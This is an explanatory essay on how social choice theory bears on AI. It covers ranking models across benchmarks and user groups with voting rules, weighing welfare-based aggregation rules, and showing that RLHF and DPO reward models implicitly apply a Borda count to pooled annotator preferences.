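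Majority voting can also work when the rankings are not single-peaked. The study examined 80 datasets from OpenML, a separate collection of machine-learning results. Only four met any of the three restrictions it tested, but majority voting gave a proper ranking on 40. An evaluator can therefore just check whether majority voting produces a cycle. But adding a model or metric may change the answer, so nobody can promise in advance that the rule will produce a ranking.

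### Giving up independence

The Borda count always produces a ranking. With three models, it gives a model two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last place. When the rankings are weighted by persons, Y gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.3 points, X gets 1.1 and Z gets 0.6. Many benchmarks use the mean win rate, which is the average share of other models that a model beats. It gives the same order, with 65% for Y, 55% for X and 30% for Z.

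Without Z, however, X beats Y by 60% to 40%. Z comes last in the count, yet including it changes which of the other two comes first. This effect is reasonably defensible, because Z's position may show how strongly each group prefers one system to the other. Students rank Z between Y and X, while programmers rank it below both, which suggests that students care more about the difference between X and Y. The original scores support this, with a gap of 28 points for students and 20 for programmers. An evaluator who accepts independence cannot use Z's position as evidence when ranking X against Y.

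But the evidence depends on which models are in the comparison. Suppose the developer of X also enters a weaker version that scores two points less than X with every group. The new model comes directly below X in every ranking, which puts it between X and Y for programmers and group C. With four models, first place earns three points, and X now beats Y by 2.1 to 1.7, even though nobody has a reason to use the new model.

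How often adding a new system changes the order of the existing ones depends on the rule. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the leaderboard of GLUE, an older language benchmark, by starting with two random systems and adding others one at a time until there were 30. With the Borda count, a new system changed the existing order about eight times on average. This happened about three times with Copeland's rule, which compares how many rivals a system beats by majority with how many beat it, and never with the average score.

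People can also manipulate a Borda count by misreporting their rankings, for instance by putting a strong rival last. Borda is said to have replied to this objection that his scheme was for honest people. When the rankings come from test results, there are no voters to misreport them, but developers still choose which models to enter.

### Giving up a full ranking

An evaluator who only needs to choose one model may not need to rank the rest. Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for a model that beats every other by majority. If there is none, the evaluator should report a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On OpenML, 21 of the 40 datasets without a proper ranking still had an outright winner, and 18 of the other 19 had a shortlist that left out at least one model. In the running example, with one vote per group, the shortlist contains all three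 models.

Another option is to keep transitivity for clear preferences and drop it for ties. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that, if the other conditions stay, some set of voters can jointly decide the ranking and each of them has a veto. If every user group has a veto, one model can rank above another only if all groups prefer it, so X, Y and Z all tie.

An evaluator could also accept a dictator. *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha, 2011) considers ranking scientific theories by how well they fit the data and using simplicity only to break ties. An evaluator could rank models by accuracy and use speed only when two are equally accurate. This meets Arrow's other four conditions, but a lead of a tenth of a point in accuracy, perhaps due to measurement noise, would outweigh any difference in speed. Someone would also have to choose the order in which the other metrics break ties.

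A rule can also return a lottery that gives each model a probability. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats on average, counting each comparison by its margin of victory. In the cycle with one vote per group, every margin is the same, so each model has a probability of one third. With programmers at 49% of users, students at 41% and group C at 10%, the margins are 18 points for X over Y, 80 for Y over Z and 2 for Z over X. In a three-way cycle, each model's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so X gets 80%, Z 18% and Y 2%. Y has the highest average score with these weights but the lowest probability, because the lottery uses only the votes and not the scores.

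In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) favour maximal lotteries for comparing AI agents. If one model beats all the others, the method picks it. The method is also unaffected by near-copies of a model and meets a version of independence. To get a longer ranking, they remove the winners and repeat the calculation with the rest. They applied it to 25 language models on AgentBench, whose eight tasks include using databases and shopping online. GPT-4 won the first round outright, and the next five rounds also had clear winners. In the seventh, ChatGLM got a probability of 0.56 and a model listed as t-bison-001 got 0.43. This split means the tasks don't establish a clear order between the two, so someone who has to buy one model still needs another way to choose.

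Lanctot and colleagues let the evaluator choose each task's weight. They contrast this with Nash averaging, which sets the weights through a mathematical game in which an imagined opponent picks the tasks. On AgentBench, Nash averaging gave 86.5% of the weight to web shopping, 13.5% to household tasks and none to the other six tasks.

### Using more than rankings

An evaluator whose scores are comparable between groups can avoid Arrow's result by averaging them. Ranking by median grade requires less comparability. Suppose 75 points or more count as good, 60 to 74 as acceptable, and anything lower as poor. X is good for programmers and poor for the other two groups, so its median grade is poor. Y is acceptable for programmers, good for one of the other groups and poor for the third, so its median is acceptable. Z is acceptable for everyone, so it ties with Y. When the number of groups is odd,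 this method meets grade-based versions of all Arrow's conditions. The order of two models depends only on their own grades, so adding another model can't change it.

The winner can then depend on the cut-offs. If a model needs 65 points to be acceptable, Z's median drops to poor and Y wins alone. Grades also have to mean the same thing to everyone. If one group's "acceptable" could be another's "good", the grades may carry no more information than rankings, and a result much like Arrow's applies again. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes a similar way to avoid Arrow's result when choosing between scientific theories.

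### Whether the theorem applies to tests

Arrow's conditions were meant for combining people's preferences, and whether they make sense for tests or metrics is a separate question. Philosophers have debated a similar question about science. Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists judge theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that no single correct procedure combines these criteria. Two scientists could weigh them differently and both be rational. Okasha treats each criterion as a voter that ranks the theories, and argues that Arrow's conditions are as reasonable here as in politics. For example, a theory that is better than another by every criterion should surely rank higher. If so, Kuhn was too optimistic in thinking that many procedures are acceptable, because Arrow's theorem implies that no procedure that uses only rankings is. Okasha's preferred solution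 is to use more information than rankings contain, as Amartya Sen proposed for social choice.

The philosopher Michael Morreau replied that unrestricted domain is inappropriate for criteria. Voters can change their minds, but the relative simplicity of the Copernican and Ptolemaic theories of the planets can't change. If the criteria can rank the theories in just a few ways, a procedure has to work only for those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Susan Hurley had made a similar argument about moral values.

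Morreau's objection works well for an evaluator who already has the results for X, Y and Z. The accuracy of these models on a fixed test won't change, so the evaluator only needs a rule that handles the existing rankings. The objection is weaker for a benchmark whose designer chooses a rule before most of the models exist. Future models may produce many different combinations of rankings, which is why Zhang and Hardt state their theorem for all lists of models. The objection is weaker still when the voters are people, because people change their minds.

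In the HELM results, majority voting produced a ranking much more often than it would have with random rankings. This suggests that benchmarks have to handle less varied results than unrestricted domain allows. But cycles did occur, mostly when metrics measured different things.

Some versions of Arrow's theorem apply to a single set of rankings, and Morreau's objection doesn't affect them. They replace independence with a neutrality condition. If the groups that prefer X to Y are exactly those that prefer Z to W, the rule must treat both pairs alike. An evaluator can reasonably reject this condition, since the same groups might gain a lot from having X instead of Y and almost nothing from having Z instead of W.

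### Arrow's and Sen's theorems in preference training

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF, with annotators as voters and a model's outputs as options. Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule can align AI systems through a democratic process. This conclusion is closer to Kuhn's claim than to Arrow's. Arrow's theorem shows that a rule based only on rankings must break at least one of his conditions. It doesn't show that several rules are equally good, or that every rule is undemocratic. A rule that breaks independence, for example, can still count every annotator equally.

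Arrow's theorem applies to some forms of preference training. A reward model gives each answer a number, so its ranking of answers can't contain a cycle. If the training method uses only annotators' rankings and has no dictator, it must violate the Pareto condition or independence for some possible set of rankings.

Mishra's stronger conclusion, that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible", relies on a theorem that Sen published in 1970. Sen considered private matters, such as the colour of a person's walls, on which that person should have the final say. He proved that no rule can handle all possible rankings, respect unanimous preferences and give at least two people each the final say over one private matter.

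Mishra's example of a conflict between individual rights and the Pareto condition does not contain one. Two annotators judge three statements: that a political party is fascist, that it is not fascist, and that the matter is complicated. The first ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the second ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra argues that respecting individual rights puts "complicated" above "fascist" and "not fascist" above "complicated". This result satisfies the Pareto condition, because the only preference the annotators share is for "complicated" over "fascist". Sen's conflict would arise if the second annotator ranked them "fascist", "not fascist", "complicated". Both would then prefer "fascist" to "not fascist", which would complete a cycle.

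The mistake in the example doesn't affect Sen's theorem, but the theorem applies more narrowly than Mishra's conclusion suggests. If a system can answer each user separately and users care only about their own answers, it can give all of them what they prefer without violating anyone's rights or a unanimous preference. The conflict can arise only if people care about what the system tells others or if everyone has to share a single answer. Either can happen with political questions, but both are unlikely when two students want different styles of explanation.

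Mishra also recommends that developers publish the voting rule they use to combine annotators' judgments. This would be useful even if neither theorem is fatal to RLHF. Two companies could hire annotators with identical preferences but combine their judgments by different rules, and their models could then behave differently. An auditor who didn't know the rules could not tell why.

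## Combining scores by the sum, the worst-off or individual claims

If a point means the same benefit to a programmer, a student and a patient, Arrow's theorem is no longer an obstacle. But with weights by person, Y still wins when the scores are added, and Z still wins under maximin. Choosing between these rules means deciding whether smaller gains to many people can make up for a large loss to a few.

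### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The best-known argument for adding is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. It is about lotteries, meaning options whose outcome depends on chance, such as a coin toss between model X and model Y. The theorem has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, so von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities can represent it.
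- The overall ranking of lotteries obeys the same axioms.
- Two lotteries that are equally good for everyone are equally good overall. If one is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall value of a lottery $p$ is a weighted sum of people's expected utilities $U_i(p)$, plus a constant:

$$V(p) = \sum_i a_i \, U_i(p) + b, \qquad a_i > 0.$$

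The last premise, a version of the Pareto condition, implies that overall value depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. If the scores in the running example are utilities, X gives the three groups 90, 50 and 45, and Y gives them 70, 78 and 40. A coin toss between X and Y gives them 80, 64 and 42.5 on average, halfway between their utilities under the two options. Since the overall ranking also obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, the overall value of the toss must be halfway between the values of X and Y. The same reasoning applies to every pair of options and every probability, and only a weighted sum plus a constant meets this requirement. The weights are positive because overall value rises when one person gains and the others are unaffected.

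Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people must also agree on the probabilities. They describe the theorem as the usual technical argument for aligning AI systems with people's combined preferences. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), for example, cites it to justify training language models towards the population's average utility. In a version of the paper's example, 70% of users would gain 1 unit of utility from one answer and the other 30% would gain 3 from another. The minority's answer has the higher average, 0.9 against 0.7, although it would lose a majority vote.

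However, the theorem leaves the weights open. An evaluator who counts requests, one who counts persons and one who counts groups can all accept every premise and still choose X, Y and Z respectively. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being any person in society. In the running example, this observer would weight the groups by number of persons and choose Y. But an observer with an equal chance of sending any request would choose X, so the argument assumes that persons are the right unit.

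The philosopher John Rawls also asked what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be. He concluded that they would protect the worst-off. Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Harsanyi's observer follows standard decision theory, while Rawls has people use maximin.

Some critics reject the premise about the overall ranking. Suppose two patients equally need a treatment, and there is only enough for one. If treating either patient would be equally good, the premise implies that tossing a coin is no better than simply picking one. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a chance. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that being passed over without a chance is itself a harm, and that the utilities should include it.

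### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

Amartya Sen raised a different objection, which the economist John Weymark later formalised. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe how people choose between gambles, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't guarantee that they measure how well people's lives go. If they don't, his proof that we should add up these utilities doesn't show that we should add up welfare.

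If people are cautious and choose between gambles as if they were maximising the expected square root of their own welfare, Harsanyi's formula adds up those square roots. Two people with welfare of 100 and 0 have a higher total than two people with 45 each, but their square roots add up to only 10, compared with 13.4 for the equal pair, so the formula favours equality. Weymark added that even using a sum is partly a convention, because other numbers can represent the same ranking of lotteries, and with those numbers the formula would no longer be a sum.

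Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply by imagining a classical utilitarian who already ranks outcomes without risk by total welfare. They assume that this person can extend the ranking to lotteries while keeping to Harsanyi's premises. By his theorem, the extended ranking is also a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Writing $w_i$ for person $i$'s welfare, the two descriptions of the same ranking fit together only if

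$$f(w_1 + \dots + w_n) = f_1(w_1) + \dots + f_n(w_n)$$

for some increasing functions $f$ and $f_i$. Square roots don't work, since $\sqrt{9 + 16}$ is 5 but $\sqrt{9} + \sqrt{16}$ is 7. If people's welfare varies continuously and independently enough, only straight-line functions work, so each person's utility is their welfare apart from a multiplier and a constant. Anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's premises must then also rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare.

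The reply depends on the assumption that the utilitarian's ranking can be extended to lotteries. It can't be extended for the cautious people described above, so someone who thinks such caution about one's own welfare makes sense can reject the assumption. Fleurbaey and Mongin also accept that the weights may be unequal.

Greaves thinks the dispute is about words. Before decision theory, she argues, "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning, so there was no quantity that Harsanyi could have confused with utility. He offered one way to make the word precise and showed what follows. She agrees with the critics that this supports only a weighted sum. Weymark remained unconvinced by another defence of Harsanyi, but he conceded in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) that it identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored.

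A benchmark score may measure neither utility nor welfare. A patient might prefer a model that reliably scores 60 to a coin toss between models that score 45 and 80, even though the toss averages 62.5. For this patient, the scores are not von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so Harsanyi's theorem does not justify adding them up.

### Rules that favour low scores

Even with perfect measures of welfare, a sum can let small gains for many people outweigh a large loss for a few. Suppose a provider with 100 users replaces Z with Y. Ten people with health questions lose 22 points each, 50 programmers gain 6 each and 40 students gain 12 each. The total rises by 560 points, so the sum favours the change. Rawls argued that reasoning like this ignores the separateness of persons, because the ten who lose don't get the others' gains. A utilitarian can answer that the other 90 users are separate persons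 too, and that keeping Z makes them worse off. If the scores understate the harm of bad medical advice, the evaluator should correct them and can still add them up.

Maximin chooses Z because Z's lowest score, 62, is higher than the other models' lowest scores, although Z is the programmers' last choice. But maximin fails to separate Z from a new model that scores 62 with group C and 80 with the other two groups. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest if those are also equal, and so on. It chooses the new model over Z, and Z from the original three.

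Both rules can give up large gains for many people to help one person slightly. A model that scored 99 with programmers and students and 61 with group C would rank below Z, whose minimum is 62, even if group C were a single person. Rawls could reply that he proposed his principles for a society's basic institutions, where a bad position affects someone's whole life, not for every choice of product. The results also depend on how finely the evaluator divides the users. If Z scored 35 for speakers of one dialect in group C, giving them their own row would lower its minimum to 35.

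Prioritarian rules are less extreme. They count everyone's gains, but a gain counts for more if the person is worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines them by the formula

$$V = g(w_1) + \dots + g(w_n),$$

where $g$ is strictly increasing and strictly concave, meaning that its curve keeps rising but gets flatter. If someone with a welfare of 10 loses 3 points and someone with 2 gains 3, the sum stays the same, but every prioritarian rule counts this as an improvement. By contrast, an evaluator who measured only the gap between groups would give X credit for becoming worse at programming. No prioritarian rule would do so, because nobody gains.

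The encyclopedia also gives a theorem that supports these rules. A ranking must be prioritarian if it treats everyone alike, satisfies the Pareto condition, favours such transfers to the worse-off, ignores people whom a choice doesn't affect, and never reverses a clear preference because of tiny changes in welfare. Leximin fails the last requirement. It ranks welfare levels of 1, 9, 12 and 15 above 1, 7, 50 and 100, but lowering everyone in the first list by a tiny amount reverses the order.

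A common family of functions is $g(w) = w^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, with $g(w) = \ln w$ when $\gamma = 1$. A larger $\gamma$ gives more priority to the worse-off. At $\gamma = 0$, the formula is the ordinary sum, and for very large $\gamma$ it behaves like leximin. A small gain for someone at 40 counts $2^\gamma$ times as much as the same gain for someone at 80. In the running example with weights by person, Y wins when $\gamma$ is below about 3.6 and Z wins when it is above. At that value, a small gain at 40 counts about twelve times as much as the same gain at 80.

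The philosopher Derek Parfit, who brought this view to wide attention, discussed a family choosing between a city, where two children would have welfare levels of 20 and 10, and a suburb, where they would have 25 and 9. The sum favours the suburb, by 34 to 30. The prioritarian rule also favours the suburb with $\gamma = 1$, but it favours the city with $\gamma = 2$. The choice therefore depends on how much priority the worse-off child is given.

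Nebel and Stefansson, in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, describe a difficulty for rules between the two extremes. A seemingly reasonable aversion to small inequalities can imply an unreasonable aversion to large ones. With $\gamma = 4$, Z narrowly wins in the running example, but the same rule ranks raising one person from 20 to 21 above raising 17 people from 80 to 100.

Prioritarian rules require comparable levels of welfare as well as comparable gains. With $\gamma = 4$, adding 30 points to all of group C's scores changes the winner from Z to Y. Prioritarianism is also about how well people's whole lives go. A high-scoring programmer may be poor and ill, so giving priority to low scores helps the people a model serves badly, who may not be the worst off. An evaluator can at least try several values of $\gamma$ and several zero points. With the original scores, Y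 wins across a wide range of $\gamma$, which is better evidence for Y than its narrow lead under the sum.

The Nash product multiplies the scores. It comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, in which each party's number is its gain over having no agreement. If each group counts once and having no assistant is worth 0, X gets 90 × 50 × 45 = 202,500, Y gets 218,400 and Z gets 261,888. Z wins partly because multiplication favours even scores, but it also has the highest unweighted sum. Its lead over Y is 2% with the average and 6% with the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product. If each person counts once instead, Y wins, and the rule is the same as the prioritarian one with $\gamma = 1$.

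The result depends heavily on what the groups would have without an agreement. If everyone already had a model that scored 40, group C would gain nothing from Y, so Y's product would be zero. Z would then win even with weights by person. This makes sense in bargaining, because group C would have no reason to agree to Y. It is harder to defend as an ethical rule, because a group's alternatives may be good or bad for unfair reasons. A defender could use a baseline that is the same for everyone, such as having no assistant.

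Sufficientarian rules give priority to ensuring that everyone has enough. In one version, gains below a threshold take absolute priority over gains above it, which the evaluator adds up only to break ties. With a threshold of 60, Z wins because it is the only model that brings every group up to that level. But with weights by person, Y wins at any threshold up to 40, X wins between 40 and 45, and Z wins from just above 45 to 62. Critics object that a tiny gain just below the threshold can outweigh any gain above it. The rule is easier to defend when the threshold has a meaning outside the test, such as the accuracy that doctors consider safe for advice about medicines, and when the evaluator sets it before seeing the scores.

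The table compares the rules. For the sum and the prioritarian rules, it shows the score that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the model's actual scores.

| Rule | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, by person | 69.5 | 70.2 | 64.6 | Y |
| Prioritarian, γ = 0.5, by person | 67.9 | 69.7 | 64.6 | Y |
| Prioritarian, γ = 1, or Nash product by person | 66.4 | 69.1 | 64.6 | Y |
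| Prioritarian, γ = 4, by person | 58.5 | 63.7 | 64.5 | Z |
| Maximin and leximin (lowest score) | 45 | 40 | 62 | Z |
| Nash product, by group (cube root) | 58.7 | 60.2 | 64.0 | Z |
| Sufficiency (share of persons below 60) | 50% | 10% | 0% | Z |

### Comparing complaints one at a time

Some philosophers think we should not aim to combine everyone's welfare into one number. In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that each person objects only on their own behalf, so many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh a large one. A person cannot reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would put a greater burden on someone else.

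To apply this to the running example, we can measure each group's complaint by how many points it loses compared with its favourite model:

| Model chosen | Programmers' complaint | Students' complaint | Group C's complaint | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 28 | 17 | 28 |
| Y | 20 | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| Z | 26 | 12 | 0 | 26 |

The strongest complaint against Y is group C's, at 22 points, but a student would lose 28 points under X and a programmer would lose 26 under Z. By this measure, nobody could reasonably reject Y. The contractualist test can therefore give a different answer from maximin, although both protect individuals from being outvoted. If the developer withdraws X, the programmers' complaint against Z shrinks to 6 points. The largest complaint against Z is then the students' 12, while group C's complaint against Y is still 22, so Z becomes the better choice.

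A contractualist could also judge a complaint by how badly off the person would be, which would help Z from the start. Scanlon also allows objections that have nothing to do with welfare. A patient could object that a developer ignored her language because its speakers are poor, even if a fair lottery among languages would have left her with the same model. An evaluator who accepted this view would report the strongest complaint against each option, who has it and why, instead of an average.

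Refusing to add up complaints becomes hard to accept when many people are affected. If one person would lose 23 points and a million people would lose 22 each, the test protects the one person. Some contractualists would allow adding complaints when the smaller ones are nearly as strong as the largest. But van Gils (2019) argues that any version of this approach works for at most two competing groups, and the running example has three.

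### Agreeing on norms and procedures

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also take a broadly contractualist view, but they apply it to the standards that a system should follow. They argue that people should negotiate norms for each social role that AI systems have, as they have done for drivers with the rules of the road. An assistant would serve its user's interests within limits that protect others. People who disagree about how to rank all possible outcomes might still agree on such limits, and no one would have to trust a developer to act for all of humanity.

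Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a language model that can write copyrighted stories. Most users might enjoy the stories, so adding up their preferences would favour allowing them. But those preferences only show what users would enjoy, not whether copying is acceptable, and a norm could give copyright holders a veto. For harmful content, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more say to the people it affects most, partly because they often know more about the harm. This can make sense even if the ultimate aim is to maximise total welfare, because a rule for combining judgments is only a means to that aim.

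An evaluator following this approach would first ask what role a system has. A coding assistant and a medical information service would face different standards, so X could pass as the first and fail as the second. The evaluator might not need to calculate an overall score. When people can't agree on norms, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms they would hypothetically agree on, or letting them use separate systems if these don't harm others. Neither suggestion fully solves the problem for a school that must buy one model for all its pupils. A norm that the model should be "good enough" at every subject would still need a threshold for each one, and the school would have to choose among the models that pass.

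Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, puts more emphasis on how people arrive at the principles. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, not to discover the true ones. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) develops this idea into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. It argues that following users' intentions is an incomplete goal for an AI system, and so is being helpful, honest and harmless. Both goals leave too much open when a system affects several parties, and neither gives enough weight to the need to justify the system's behaviour to everyone affected. The paper proposes aligning AI systems with principles that come from fair processes instead.

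These principles can vary with the setting. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise allows for differences in local customs, and holds that a system works well when it meets the needs of users and society in a way that fits that society's guiding principles. An evaluator would therefore need to test the system and also find out who has a claim on it and whether those people had a fair say in the principles. A high average score would not make up for leaving group C out of the process.

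*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* describes a process in which people choose principles for an AI system without knowing what position they will have. The public can evaluate a principle more easily than a large dataset of individual choices. But the veil doesn't guarantee agreement, since Harsanyi and Rawls reasoned from similar positions of ignorance to different rules. If the participants still disagree after deliberating, they may have to vote, which requires a voting rule.

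*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on John Broome's theory of fairness to argue that AI systems should respect people's claims in proportion to their strength, which can mean deciding by chance. Suppose a developer can fix the problems of only one of three groups this year, and the strengths of their claims are in the ratio 5 to 3 to 2. A lottery could give the groups chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. The group with the weakest claim would have some chance of success, but the developer would have to justify the numbers 5, 3 and 2 to the groups that lost.

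## What preference training does when people disagree

RLHF uses one reward model to represent the preferences of many annotators, so fitting the model settles their disagreements even if the developer never chose a voting rule. Researchers have worked out which rule this amounts to.

### From pooled votes to one score

X, Y and Z now stand for three styles of answer that a model could learn to give. Everyone in the running example votes once on each pair, for the style with the higher score. If the developer doesn't record who cast which vote, the data contain only the win rates $p(a,b)$, the share of votes that answer $a$ gets against answer $b$. X gets 60% against Y, Y gets 90% against Z, and X and Z tie.

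No Bradley–Terry scores fit all three results. The first two imply that X should get 93% against Z, but it gets 50%. The developer's software finds a compromise by minimising

$$L(r) = -\sum_{a,b} \mu(a)\,\mu(b)\,p(a,b)\,\ln \sigma(r_a - r_b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\mu(a)$ is answer $a$'s share of the answers in the comparison data, and the developer draws the two answers in each pair independently. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every score is zero. If comparing an answer with itself counts as half a win, this means that for every answer $a$

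$$\sum_c \mu(c)\,\sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_c \mu(c)\,p(a,c).$$

The right side is the answer's average win rate, which is its Borda count written as a share. The left side is the same increasing function of $r_a$ for every answer. One answer therefore scores higher than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) for data in which every pair of answers appears equally often. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score. In the running example, Y's fitted score is 0.28 above X's and 0.99 above Z's, so the reward model predicts that 57% of people prefer Y to X, although 60% prefer X.

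Y also has the highest average score in the original table, but the votes don't guarantee this. If programmers scored X at 92 instead of 90, X would have the higher average, by 70.5 to 70.2. Nobody's vote would change, so the reward model would still put Y first.

As with any Borda count, annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. If half the programmers claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y would fall behind X and the programmers would get their favourite.

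### Strong preferences count for less

A Borda count reflects how many of the other answers a person likes less, but not how much less. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American programme for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users gain a little, but students who need the grant to afford college may lose a lot.

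Giving strong preferences their full weight would not always be better, because a rule that limits everyone's influence also limits the influence of fanatics. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Aouad and colleagues describe the same effect as a change in how much weight each person gets. In a simplified setting, they show that the more predictable a person's choices are, the less weight standard training gives their utilities. When they simulated annotators with language models calibrated to real people, the standard reward model disagreed with the population's average preferences in 12% of cases.

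Disagreement can also come from the instructions that annotators receive. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts, the one trained only on helpfulness for 52.4%, and the one trained on both for 25.1%. Pooling the data therefore determined how the model traded helpfulness against safety, though nobody had chosen that tradeoff.

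### How the choice of comparisons changes the winner

The shares $\mu$ describe how the developer collected the data, not what people want. In the running example, X beats Y head to head, but Y does much better than X against Z. The reward model ranks X first if Z makes up less than 20% of the answers in the comparison data, and Y first if Z makes up more. This happens even with unlimited votes.

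Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that the same thing can happen when people choose with some randomness. They mainly study direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that adjusts the language model to fit the comparisons without a separate reward model. It follows the Borda count too. In their first example, two equally common types of user each choose according to their own Bradley–Terry model:

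| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average reward. It comes first in training, by about 0.1 percentage points of win rate, if response 3 makes up 2% of the comparison data and the other two are equally common. If response 3's share rises to 4%, response 1 comes first instead, by about 0.02 points. Response 1 leads by 1.7 points if all three responses are equally common.

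Response 2 loses because a win rate can't exceed 100%. Type B prefers it to response 3 by 5 points of reward and chooses it 99% of the time, so an even stronger preference would barely raise its win rate. If everyone chose less consistently, as if all differences in reward were half as large, response 2 would win with equal shares. Random errors help here because they show which preferences are weak.

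Their second example is about the length of summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, and no type strongly wants them. But when all types and lengths are equally common, medium summaries get 50.3% of the votes against each alternative, so training favours them. Some people would defend this outcome because medium summaries are also the maximin choice, giving everyone at least 1 while each alternative leaves two types with nothing. But training favours them because types A and C narrowly outvote type B when the alternative is short, and types B and C narrowly outvote type A when it is long, not because they protect the worst-off.

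Shirali and colleagues looked for similar cases in surveys by the Pew Research Center. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from how often each group chose each option. The third option had the highest Borda count, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Moving 20% of the comparison data from some options to others was enough to change the Borda winner.

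The researchers picked this question as an illustration, and most questions were less sensitive. Across 1,519 questions, changing the mix of comparisons could alter the Borda ranking in 306 (20%) and the top option in 136 (9%). In half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the data was enough to change the ranking. The survey options also differ from chatbot answers, and the researchers had to infer the rewards.

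### What anonymous votes cannot reveal

A developer cannot, in general, work out the average utility from the votes, even with a better method of analysis, because populations with different average utilities can produce identical votes.

Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(a)-u(b)))$, where $\beta$ again measures how reliably people pick the better option. Let $\beta$ be 5. About 19.9% of people get a utility of 1 from answer $a$ and 0 from answer $b$, and they vote for $a$ 99.3% of the time. The other 80.1% get 0 from $a$ and 0.1 from $b$, and they vote for $b$ only 62.2% of the time. The votes split exactly 50 to 50, although the average utility is 0.199 for $a$ and 0.080 for $b$. Swapping the names of the answers gives a second population that also splits 50 to 50 but in which $b$ is the answer with the higher average utility,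 so no method that uses only these votes can tell the two populations apart.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved an impossibility result of this kind for people who always choose their favourite. Shirali and colleagues extended it to every continuous model of how people choose.

Knowing which votes came from the same person helps show whether people have real preferences. If each person in the example voted twice on the same pair, and the second vote were independent of the first, 62% would give the same answer both times, compared with 50% if everyone were indifferent. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate how much preferences vary, which lets them approximately correct the training method. In the example, two votes per person still don't identify the better answer, because as many people would choose $a$ twice as would choose $b$ twice. With three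 votes each, 23.8% of people would always choose $a$ and 19.3% would always choose $b$, which shows that the stronger preferences are on $a$'s side. Real annotators may remember their earlier answers, so their votes would not be fully independent.

Developers learn even more if they know each annotator's type and ask one person of every type about each pair. Let $\Delta_u$ be the difference in reward between two responses for type $u$. Among the cases in which all types agree, the odds of the first response are

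$$\prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}.$$

The sum of the differences in reward determines these odds, so they show which response has the higher average reward. In the first example by Shirali and colleagues, response 2's total reward is 1 higher than response 1's, and it wins 73% of the unanimous cases. But types A and B agree on this pair less than 1% of the time, so the developer would discard over 99% of the labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any method that learns the best model directly from such labels must discard cases where the types disagree. Training a separate reward model for each type avoids discarding these labels but takes more resources.

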